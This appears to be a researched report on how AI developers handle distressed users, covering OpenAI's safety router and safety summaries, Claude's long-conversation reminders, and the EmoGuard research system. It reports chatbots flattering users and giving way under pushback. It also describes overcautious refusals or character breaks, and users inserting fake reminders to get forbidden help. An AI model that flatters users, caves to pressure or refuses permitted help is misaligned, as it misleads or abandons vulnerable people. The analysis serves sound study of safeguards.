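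A supervisor is easier for the developer to change than the primary model. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5 Instant were seven weeks apart, whereas a company can rewrite a supervisor's instructions in a day and restore the old ones if the new ones work badly. Retraining may be getting faster. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude retrained models by itself to correct ten kinds of failure, such as violations of privacy. Claude found a fix for all ten that improved scores on the target tests without making the models less capable. But Kutasov and colleagues found that a better score on a target test is an unreliable guide, and clinicians will still need time to check the replies.

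A supervisor is also easier to audit, because it can record which message it reacted to and what it did. Retraining slightly changes billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read a rule such as "don't confirm delusions" in them, so auditors have to test the model's behaviour and can miss side effects. The October model's accuracy on a test of factual questions, for instance, was 44%, down from its predecessor's 46%. The difference may be chance, but few people would look for it in an update about mental health. Auditors can also read the reasoning some models write before answering, but Lindsey expects this to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

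Retraining can also lose its effect over a long conversation, as the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies pile up. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) describes a test in which five models replied to the same escalating delusional conversation after receiving a short, medium or long portion of it. Human raters found that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stepped in more firmly, as if the extra evidence helped them recognise the problem. A supervisor that receives only the latest few messages is less exposed to the influence of a long conversation, but it also misses that evidence.

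Some companies, such as companion app makers that rent their model from a larger developer, may be unable to retrain it. They can still add a second model to supervise its conversations.

As the primary model improves, a supervisor has fewer bad replies to correct. Suppose a supervisor checks one reply in each of 1,000 conversations with users in crisis, catching 90% of bad replies and wrongly objecting to 1% of good ones. If 36% of the replies are bad, the top of Transluce's range for delusions and mania in recent models, the supervisor raises about 330 alarms, of which 324 are correct. If only 2% are bad, the bottom of that range, it raises about 28 alarms, and 10 of those would replace a good reply.

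No published study appears to compare retraining and supervision directly. The PAIR-SAFE paper, which describes a research system where a second model judges the first one's drafts, says that it doesn't. The closest is a test in the Astra card, in which OpenAI ran its conversations about self-harm and violence on the model alone, and again with a safeguard that gathers warning signs from several conversations. That test can show what supervision adds to a model with strong safety training, but not whether a supervisor could have made up for weaker training. A full comparison would test a chatbot's original model and its retrained one, each with and without the supervisor. Transluce has published its simulated users and scoring rules, so an outside team with its own supervisor could run that experiment on any pair of models available through an API.

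## Switching to another model mid-conversation: ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI began sending some distressed users' messages to a different model before it retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025. Many users objected, partly because they often couldn't tell when this was happening.

A router is software that reads a message and picks the model that will answer it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent easy questions to a fast chat model and harder ones to a reasoning model. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said within days that it had fixed faulty routing, and it brought back GPT-4o, the older model it had just removed. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told Fortune he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, but he couldn't confirm it.

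### From the announcement to the first switches

On September 2, shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected.

OpenAI chose reasoning models mainly because they spend longer working through the context before they answer. This gives them a better chance of connecting a question about pills with a goodbye to friends an hour earlier. OpenAI had also trained them with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety guidelines before it replies. In the company's tests, reasoning models followed such guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick. These are good general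 reasons, but the announcement included no results for conversations with distressed people.

By late September, users were noticing replies from models they hadn't chosen. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The router worked message by message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

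Suppose a man has chosen GPT-4o and is chatting about dinner when he writes, "I don't see the point of any of this anymore." The router classifies the message as sensitive and sends it to the more careful model to answer. He then asks how long to boil the pasta. The router checks again, detects nothing sensitive, and GPT-4o answers.

Routing each message separately limits the effect of a false alarm to one reply, but a crisis usually lasts longer than one message. If the man answers the careful reply with "ok, thanks", the router may send him straight back to GPT-4o while he is still in danger, unless it gives enough weight to what he wrote a minute earlier.

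The router may not always have switched back as Turley described. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user complains that the chat stayed on a limited version of GPT-5 whatever the topic. OpenAI's support team attributed this to the safety routing test, but the user suspected a bug. It is unclear from this one complaint how common the problem was.

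### What users inferred about the triggers

heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that OpenAI didn't explain how emotional a message had to be to cause a switch, so users tried to work it out. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges between one user and ChatGPT. The technical data for each reply included the name of the model that wrote it. When the router switched models, that name was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

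None of the examples that Lex discusses in detail shows distress. The user had named the chatbot Nexus. GPT-5, the selected model, answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the router sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to gpt-5-chat-safety. The router also switched models after a pleased remark addressed to Nexus and after a question about whether Nexus and the underlying language model had different opinions. Lex concluded that the router reacts to any emotional or personal way of addressing the chatbot.

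The evidence for the model's name is fairly good because, according to The Decoder, it comes from ChatGPT's own data and other users found similar results. It also fits Turley's mention of a specially designed GPT-5, although he doesn't use the name. Users also found a second name, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to appear when a request might be illegal. OpenAI's statements about distress don't mention that name.

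The evidence about the triggers is weaker. All 48 exchanges involve one user and one persona, and another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, did the analysis. The two requests to distil a reply differ in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in the conversation, so the earlier messages may have caused the different results. A better test would send the same message many times in new conversations and change one element at a time. The sample is also too small to show how often the router switched ordinary users.

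Lex also argues that OpenAI contradicted itself by announcing a router for acute distress and then using it for emotional topics in general. But OpenAI's September 2 post mentions acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. Still, few readers of that post would have expected thanking a chatbot by name to count as one.

If Lex is right about the triggers, the classifier may have mislabeled affection as distress. Or OpenAI, which counts unhealthy attachment among the risks it tries to reduce, may have wanted affectionate messages to go to a more careful model. Users would see the same switch either way, but OpenAI should improve the classifier if the switches were a mistake and explain the policy publicly if they were deliberate.

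Even an accurate router would often switch models on people who talk to ChatGPT a lot. If it wrongly switched 1% of harmless messages, someone who sent 50 harmless messages a day would get a reply from the wrong model about every other day. The rate would probably be higher for people who talk about their feelings, because their harmless messages look more like the ones the router is meant to catch. These people are also the most likely to notice a change of voice.

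### A careful reply or a quick one

On October 3, the day it released the retrained GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to that model when a user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now performed just as well as GPT-5 Thinking in these conversations, and the router would use it "to more quickly provide helpful and beneficial responses". *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI's overview of its safeguards, published the same month, gives the same explanation. Neither document describes what happens to users who have chosen a reasoning model, but presumably they stay with it.

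In September, OpenAI had accepted slower replies in the hope that they would be more careful. A reasoning model may write out lengthy working before it begins its answer, and the user has to wait. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take the pause as a rejection and close the app, but a quick reply that agrees with their despair would be worse. By its own account, OpenAI no longer had to choose between speed and care after retraining, because the fast model had learned in advance how to answer such messages.

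The October notes give no scores to support this claim. If anything, the claim was too modest, since GPT-5 Thinking scored only about half as well as the retrained Instant on the mental health test in the GPT-5.1 system card. For part of September, the router may have been sending people to a slower model that failed more than half of the hard cases on that test. This could still have been an improvement for many of them, because the August version of Instant did poorly on a similar test. But GPT-5 Thinking's low score suggests that extra reasoning time is of limited use if the model hasn't learned what a good reply looks like.

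Reasoning models also cost more to run. The Decoder reported that after GPT-5's launch, the general router raised the share of users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Sending distressed users to Instant would have saved some money, although speed is the only reason OpenAI gave.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6, which came to ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, can begin answering while it is still thinking and then add to the answer. A frightened user might get a kind first sentence at once and more considered advice a little later. But if the model's further reasoning showed that the first sentence was a mistake, the user would already have read it.

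### Consent and disclosure

Many of the angriest users were paying for the right to choose a model. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had acted. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared this to having to watch television with the parental controls on when there are no children in the house.

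Lex also argues that silently switching models could be deceptive under Australian consumer law, because the company may be delivering a different product from the one the customer chose. OpenAI could cite its September 2 blog post as notice, but the post said only that the practice would begin "soon", so a subscriber on September 27 couldn't tell from it that another model had written the reply on the screen.

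The case for overriding the user's choice is strongest for people who chose GPT-4o. Even before the October update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The clinicians' later ratings and Transluce's simulations are also evidence against GPT-4o. Many people chose GPT-4o for its warmth, and someone who did so while feeling well may not have thought about which model they would want if they became suicidal.

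An opt-out would also create a problem, because the people most attached to a model would be among the first to opt out, and some of them are the people the router is meant to protect. One solution would be to let adults opt out for affectionate or philosophical conversations, but still switch models when there are explicit signs of suicidal intent or psychosis. This would respect most of the choices users complained about losing, but it would require a classifier that can tell these kinds of conversation apart.

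Disclosure is easier to provide than an opt-out, but OpenAI offered a weak form of it, in which ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The user has to suspect a switch before he asks. The router also treats every message separately, so it may send his question, "Which model are you?", to GPT-4o, which could truthfully name itself even though GPT-5 wrote the reply that made him suspicious. If Lex is right about the triggers, asking about the chatbot's identity could also cause a switch.

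A label on each reply would avoid this, and some users apparently saw one. In another post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user describes repeatedly getting answers labelled "GPT-5 used" after choosing GPT-4o. Without an explanation, the user wasn't sure whether ChatGPT had switched models or mislabelled the replies.

A fuller explanation could hurt, though. Lex objects that OpenAI implicitly treats everyone it switches as a possible crisis case by describing the router as a response to acute distress. A notice reading "We changed models because you seem distressed" would make that explicit, perhaps to someone who had only said thank you. A neutral label with a link to a page about the router would show users which model had replied without suggesting that anything was wrong with them.

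Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains to users why a request might go to a different model and how to manage automatic switching. It shows that a company can document automatic switching for the people it affects. But the page covers a narrow set of high-risk requests that could involve misuse, not distress, so it isn't evidence of how a suicidal person would react to such an explanation.

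OpenAI later gave users a way to appeal a similar error. In January 2026 it began using a model to predict which users were under 18, and adults wrongly placed in the teen version could verify their age with a selfie. OpenAI could not verify distress this way, but it could have let users report a mistaken switch.

### The router after GPT-4o

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and low-cost Go plan to reasoning models. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could choose Thinking themselves. OpenAI presented this as giving them more choice. The Decoder reported that the router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers and that OpenAI might bring it back for free users once the technology improved.

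Free users probably lost less protection than The Decoder and Storyboard18 (2025) suggested. Both reported the loss of a safeguard, because the router had been sending distressed people to models better able to help them. But under the October change, distressed messages from free users on the automatic setting already went to an Instant model, and after December those users started with one. Any loss therefore depended on whether GPT-5.2 Instant handled distress as well as the October model had. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant had improved enough to manage these conversations. There was reason for some caution, since GPT-5.1 Instant had lost a little of the October model's gain.

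Paying users could still choose GPT-4o until OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, along with GPT-4.1 and several other models. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) wrote that newer models offered the warmth and customisation that people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among paying users was higher. OpenAI didn't give distress as a reason for the retirement. It promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and repeated its principle of treating adults like adults, which was close to what the router's critics had asked for.

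By then, complaints about the router had become part of a larger campaign to save GPT-4o. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu treats the router as one of several changes to GPT-4o's service before its retirement. Users could still select GPT-4o, but another model might answer their most personal messages. The posts can't show how most rerouted users felt, because people who didn't mind or didn't notice had little reason to use the hashtag.

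Retiring GPT-4o removed the clearest reason for the router, which was to move people in distress off an older, less safe model. A few older models remained available to paying users for some months, including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI scheduled for removal on June 27, 2026. In the chat tab, GPT-6 now offers several levels of reasoning within one model, so OpenAI could use more reasoning on a worrying message without switching models.

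It is unclear whether a separate safety router still operates. Between October 3, 2025 and August 18, 2026, OpenAI's model release notes contain no further entry about routing sensitive conversations. The new protections for these conversations that OpenAI described in May 2026 included the safety summaries, which don't require switching models.

### No published error rates

OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the router missed distressed users, how often it moved ordinary messages by mistake, or how long people waited for a reply. It also does not appear to have published results on what happened to people afterwards, such as whether they contacted a crisis line, kept talking or closed the app.

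The nearest figures are indirect. The clinicians' ratings compare the replies of two models, so they show what a user might gain from a switch, but not whether the router switched the right users. OpenAI reported a fall in poor replies about self-harm in real use, but it introduced other safeguards in the same period, so the router's effect can't be separated from theirs.

The router's potential benefit depends heavily on the missing sensitivity figure. If the router had sent every message about suicide or self-harm from GPT-4o users to the October model, it could have reduced the undesirable replies they received by 52%, the difference that clinicians found between the two models. Catching 90% of the messages would have reduced those replies by about 47%, and catching half would have reduced them by 26%. These estimates assume that the missed messages were no harder to answer than the caught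 ones, and that the clinicians' difficult test cases were typical of real conversations.

OpenAI could have measured the router's effect during the test that Turley announced. Clinicians could have reviewed a random sample of anonymised messages, including some that the router did not switch to another model, and judged which ones needed a more careful reply. To compare the replies without leaving anyone in distress with the weaker model, OpenAI could have generated GPT-4o's answers to the same messages afterwards and shown them only to the clinicians.

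## Private notes to the primary model: ChatGPT's safety summaries and Claude's reminders

With a nudge, the model the user chose still writes the reply, which avoids the router's most visible problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both add text to their models' input. OpenAI has a model write notes about the particular user, while Anthropic's best-known reminder goes to Claude whenever a conversation runs long.

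### Two conversations and a note

OpenAI has a specially trained model write safety summaries, which are notes on earlier warning signs. ChatGPT is meant to use them only when a serious concern comes up, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or attachment to the chatbot.

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday night that he has lost his job and given his dog to a neighbour, and that everyone would be better off without him. ChatGPT gives him a crisis line, and he closes the app. The safety model writes, "On Monday the user expressed suicidal thoughts. He had lost his job and given away his dog. He mentioned no method." On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks whether a pharmacy will let him collect three months of sleeping pills at once.

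People ask that before long trips, so without the note ChatGPT might explain how to arrange it. With the note, it has reason to hold back that advice, ask how he has been since Monday and encourage him to call someone tonight. If he asks for a pasta recipe instead, the note should not affect the reply.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the system decides on Thursday that Monday's note matters. This is hard because the question about pills looks serious only when read with the note, so presumably something compares new messages with the stored notes.

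Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a summary, how much earlier context to consider and how long to consider it. OpenAI hasn't published how long that is. If a summary expires too soon, ChatGPT can't connect what a user said on Monday with what he says on Thursday. A man who has recovered may still get wary answers when he asks about refilling a prescription if the summary lasts too long.

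People disagree about how long a chatbot should remember their painful experiences. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own supportive chatbots, one participant wanted to keep every memory. Another wanted to block some temporarily, because people's readiness to revisit the past changes with their emotional state. These participants were discussing ordinary memories, however, and a safety note that the user could switch off would do little to help someone trying to hide a harmful plan.

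### Why a note can steer a reply so strongly

OpenAI keeps the safety summaries separate from the memories that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies, which is sensible because those memories could weaken its judgment about risk. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that memories of a user's emotional state or circumstances can make a risky request seem more justified or forgivable. For example, a chatbot with a stored memory that a user is exhausted may be more likely to grant a request it should refuse.

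The paper's countermeasure is also a private note. A model writes a reminder of two to four sentences not to use personal memories to excuse a dangerous request. The reminder is not allowed to quote the memories or the request. This prevents factual errors about the user, but it also means the primary model can't learn from the note what happened on Monday.

Even a short description of a user can have a large effect on a model's behavior. MIT reports that in a study of five language models, a condensed user profile in the model's memory increased agreeableness more than anything else tested. A safety summary is meant to make the model more cautious instead, but the result suggests that its wording matters a good deal.

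### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested the May 2026 updates on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. It reported these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI published no starting rates. But if the figures are relative increases, a 50% increase means that the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 67%, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. ChatGPT would then have failed to respond safely in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update.

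The gains can't be credited to the notes alone, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise gradual warning signs and to use the notes carefully. The first row suggests that this training improved results considerably by itself, since in a single conversation ChatGPT already has the earlier messages and shouldn't need a note about them.

OpenAI separately tested the notes in everyday chats, where users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This suggests that the notes don't generally make everyday replies worse. But some bad replies to the few users whose notes were wrong might not noticeably change the average.

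Independent evidence shows that scattered warning signs are a problem. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compared conversations in which the user's distress was concentrated with others in which it was dispersed. In a dispersed conversation, a student asking for help with coursework might mention poor sleep, then a lost appetite, then missed classes. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of the concentrated conversations but only 59% to 87% of the dispersed ones. All six models tested fell short in some conversations. A note that gathers such signs might therefore help even within a single chat.

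### When the note is wrong

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concludes that they are generally accurate. But an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small error or, if the scale starts at 1, that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. These two cases would affect users very differently.

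Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to help her suicidal brother, and the note attributes the suicidal thoughts to her. A week later she asks about painkillers after a tooth extraction, and ChatGPT withholds the dose and asks whether she is safe. An error that understates the risk is more dangerous. If the man with the sleeping pills changed the subject when ChatGPT asked about a plan, and the note records that he denied having one, ChatGPT may be less careful than it would have been without a note.

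A mistake in a note can affect every relevant conversation until the note expires, while a mistake by the router affects only one reply. The woman can't correct a note she doesn't know exists, and OpenAI doesn't say whether users can read the notes about them.

If ChatGPT only asks her a gentle question, the mistake confuses her briefly, but a refusal can feel like a rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a paper on the harm that abrupt refusals can do, cites users who found them "arbitrary" and "unsettling" and felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper argues that ending a supportive conversation this way can leave a severely distressed person isolated, though the users' accounts can't show how often refusals cause such harm.

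### Claude's reminders

Claude reads a system prompt, a long set of instructions from Anthropic, at the start of every conversation in its app. These instructions can have less influence as the conversation grows, so Anthropic sometimes adds a reminder to the end of the user's latest message, where Claude reads it just before replying.

Anthropic's autumn 2025 prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mentioned only the long-conversation reminder. Claude was to follow it if relevant and otherwise continue normally. By April 2026, the Opus 4.7 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* listed six reminders and warnings. According to the prompt, Anthropic might send one because a message had triggered a classifier or some other condition had been met. The same six appear in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9.

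Judging by their names, four of the other five concern images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property, and the fifth is a general system warning. None is named for suicide or mental health, so the long-conversation reminder is the most likely to affect a distressed user. But length is a crude sign of danger, because a programmer in the fourth hour of a project may trigger the reminder and someone who mentions suicide in her first message may not.

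Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes parts of the reminder that users saw. Claude was not to open a reply by praising the user's idea, and was to evaluate theories critically and give honest feedback even when it was unwelcome. If the user showed signs of mania or psychosis, Claude was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. This would have been good advice for ChatGPT when it spent weeks flattering Allan Brooks about his mathematics.

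The autumn 2025 system prompts also contain the passage about psychosis, but not the instructions about praise and critical evaluation. If Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 received the version of the reminder that Fitzgerald quotes, it repeated old instructions and added new ones partway through the conversation.

### Users who saw the reminder or felt its effects

The reminder wasn't always private. According to Fitzgerald, it appeared in the log of Claude's reasoning shown to users, while Claude's tone turned from friendly to critical. One user reported that all of their recent conversations with Claude, if long enough, became discussions of how annoying the reminders were.

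Fitzgerald's article is a polemic and doesn't count cases, so it can't show how common this was. Fitzgerald also reads the quoted passages as telling Claude to be cold and to treat long conversations as suspicious, but they contain neither instruction. The effect on the user is still easy to believe. Someone who has heard for fifty messages that her theory is brilliant, and then gets a list of its flaws, will wonder which opinion to trust.

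Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to remove the reminder and build safety into training and hidden systems instead. If the reminder were hidden, users would no longer read instructions telling Claude to watch them for symptoms, but Claude's tone would still change and users would have no explanation for it.

Codependent AI, a group that promotes relationships with AI personas, published the most detailed account of an abrupt change in Claude's behaviour. Its co-founder Mary Vale relied on Simon, a persona played by Claude. At about 3 a.m. one day in September 2025, when she was vulnerable, Claude broke character, treated her attachment as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. Later that morning she explained the relationship, and Claude apologised profusely and eventually resumed the persona.

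Vale blames a reminder set off by keywords. But Claude's standing instructions also told it to raise such concerns, so it could have done so without a reminder. Some details of her account are also doubtful. She identifies the model as Sonnet 4.5, but she published her first version of the story on September 10, and that model's official identifier is dated September 29.

Claude's apology is weak evidence that its concern was mistaken, because chatbots often give way when a user objects. If the concern was justified, she talked Claude out of it in only about six hours. If it wasn't, Claude took away the voice she relied on in the middle of the night. Either way, it would have been kinder for Claude to stay warm while raising the concern.

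Users noticed a milder oddity in spring 2026, when Claude kept telling them to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why. Noqta reported that the advice sometimes came at 8:30 in the morning and blamed Claude's wellbeing instructions and the long-conversation reminder. But the wellbeing instructions in the April and November prompts don't mention bedtime. Anthropic's Sam McAllister called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models, which suggests that training may be the cause.

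### Instructions inside the user's message

Attaching a reminder to the user's message also creates a risk that Claude will mistake it for something the user wrote. A woman who has been talking about her divorce would be baffled if Claude thanked her for asking it to be more critical. There appears to be no published case of this, but the format doesn't rule it out.

Users can also add fake reminders to their own messages. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn, especially if it encourages Claude to act against its values, and says that genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions. This makes fake reminders less useful for getting forbidden help, but Claude still has to decide whether an instruction to be stricter is genuine.

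A separate channel would make the difference clearer. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers using its API can insert an instruction partway through a conversation, which the model treats as a system instruction rather than the user's text. This is also cheaper than editing the opening instructions, because the service can reuse its stored processing of the earlier conversation. But the November prompt for Opus 5 still describes the long-conversation reminder as text that Anthropic appends to the person's message.

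### From reminders to standing instructions

Anthropic has changed the standing instructions much more than the published description of the reminders. jsynowiec compared successive prompts up to Opus 4.7 and found that the section on reminders hadn't changed since it was introduced. The November version mostly shortens that section. The section on users' wellbeing grew from seven sentences in the autumn 2025 prompts to thirteen paragraphs in the November one.

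Several of the additions could reduce the friction that users described. Since at least April 2026, Anthropic has told Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. The November prompt adds that Claude can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs. When Claude becomes concerned partway through a conversation, it should say so kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". Anthropic doesn't say whether complaints led to these changes. If Claude follows these instructions from the first message, a later reminder should change its behavior less noticeably.

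Anthropic can also remove protections this way. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) includes a summary of the differences between the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt dropped explicit rules meant to discourage dependency, such as one against inviting users to continue the conversation.

The published prompts are also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of the prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that were missing from its published prompt. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which instructions Claude had in a particular conversation.

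### Anthropic's account of its safeguards

In December 2025, Anthropic said it addresses suicide and self-harm through training, the system prompt and a classifier that scans active conversations. When the classifier detects a possible risk, the app shows a banner with ways to reach a trained person by phone or chat. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. Anthropic doesn't say that the classifier sends Claude a note, so Claude may reply without being told that the banner has appeared.

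According to Anthropic's safety protocol, the banner also appears for stories centred on suicide and for users who want to help someone else. The company accepts some unnecessary banners to miss fewer people who need one. It is more careful about ending conversations. Some Claude models can end a persistently abusive conversation, but not when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*.

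Anthropic's tests help explain why a reminder might be useful partway through a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.1, were 97.2% and 56%. Anthropic also asked its models to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%. This is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

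A similar test of flattery gave much lower scores. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which its testers found could feel excessive. Fitzgerald made much the same complaint about the reminder, so pushback isn't necessarily more welcome when it comes from training instead of a note.

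Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, so they measure the trained models, not the effect of added text. The best sign that added text can help is from June 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and reported that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Those updates don't apply to the API, so a companion app that uses the model through the API has to write its own instructions.

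## Advising a role-playing character: EmoGuard

Nudging is harder in companion apps because the primary model is playing a character. Advice to be gentle may clash with that character, especially if the user has chosen to talk to a demon or a sadist. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system for this situation. EmoGuard, a supervisor, advises the character during the conversation, and EmoEval tests whether simulated users with mental health problems get worse after talking to the character.

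### Three advisers and a manager

EmoGuard reads the conversation after every three turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply. The Emotion Watcher module looks for distress, frustration or struggle. The Thought Refiner looks for distorted thinking and contradictions in what the user writes, and the Dialog Guide suggests where the character could take the conversation. A Manager then merges their findings into short advice that suits the character's traits.

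In the paper's one worked example, the character is Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive. A user apologises for taking up his time, and he tells her that he isn't in the business of handouts. EmoGuard advises him to sound calm and slightly less detached, to point out the power found in close relationships, and to move the conversation towards balancing power with such relationships.

EmoGuard gives advice at each interval whether or not anything is wrong. SHIELD, a supervisor described in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025), instead stays silent or shows a warning. EmoGuard therefore doesn't need a threshold for raising an alarm, but its advice also changes conversations that were going well.

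The advisers' instructions can improve between conversations. After a full cycle of simulated chats, EmoEval selects those where the user's questionnaire score rose past a set threshold. A language model playing a psychologist reads them and names likely causes, such as phrasing that upset the user. The system adds these causes to the advisers' written profiles, alongside those from earlier cycles. Qiu and colleagues call this training, though it changes the advisers' written instructions rather than the underlying model.

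### Simulated patients meet popular villains

EmoEval's users are language models playing patients. Each has a cognitive model, the kind of structured description of a person's beliefs, emotions and habits that therapists write in cognitive behavioural therapy. Two licensed clinical psychologists wrote these descriptions of fictional patients, using summaries of therapy transcripts as inspiration.

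The patients talked to four characters on Character.AI, each with more than 5 million recorded interactions: Alex Volkov, the Joker, a sadist called Sukuna, and a Possessive Demon. Each character appeared in two of the platform's styles, the quick and witty "Meow" and the more strategic "Roar". For each character, style and condition, three patients had eight conversations of ten turns. Another model, the Dialog Manager, kept the patients from repeating themselves and steered the conversations towards topics where the character might misbehave.

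The patients filled in a questionnaire before and after each conversation: the PHQ-9 for depression, the PDI for delusions or the PANSS for psychosis. The PHQ-9 scores how often a person has had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks, giving a total from 0 to 27. Clinicians normally score the PANSS after an interview, but in EmoEval the simulated patients assessed themselves.

The deterioration rate is the share of conversations after which the score was higher than before:

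R = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(afterᵢ > beforeᵢ)

N is the number of conversations, and the term in the sum is 1 if the score rose and 0 otherwise. A rise of a single point therefore counts as much as a rise of ten. These are the rates without EmoGuard:

| Condition | Meow, average | Roar, average | Range across characters and styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% | 20.8% to 100% |
| Delusion | 91.7% | 94.8% | 75.0% to 100% |
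| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% | 25.0% to 58.3% |

The delusion row is hard to interpret because EmoEval has no control condition, such as a chat about gardening with a bland character. All four characters may be very bad for someone with delusions, or the scores might rise after almost any conversation.

For depression, Qiu and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of conversations after which the PHQ-9 total rose by at least five points, a change that clinical researchers consider meaningful for an individual. By this measure, most characters did much less harm. Alex Volkov in the Roar style raised the depression score in every conversation, but by five points or more in only 29.2% of them.

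### From 9.4% to zero

Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on two risky combinations, Alex Volkov in Roar and the Possessive Demon in Meow. Without the guard, 9.4% of Alex's simulated patients and 4.2% of the demon's got worse by five points or more. With the guard, none did, even before the advisers' instructions were revised.

The threshold makes this result look slightly better than it is. With the unrevised guard, 8.3% of Alex's patients still got worse by more than three points, which, taken literally, means by exactly four. After one round of revision, that figure also fell to zero.

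A bigger problem is that the unguarded rates don't match those given earlier in the paper for the same characters. A separate experiment that removed EmoGuard's modules one at a time has the same mismatch, but in the opposite direction. The table gives the share of conversations in which depression got worse by five points or more. The last column comes from a rerun of the main test with Claude 3 Haiku playing the patients instead of GPT-4o.

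| Character and style | Main test, no guard | Guard experiments, no guard | Guard experiments, with guard | Rerun with Claude 3 Haiku, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Volkov, Roar | 29.2% | 9.4% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Possessive Demon, Meow | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Sukuna, Meow | 4.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 54.2% |

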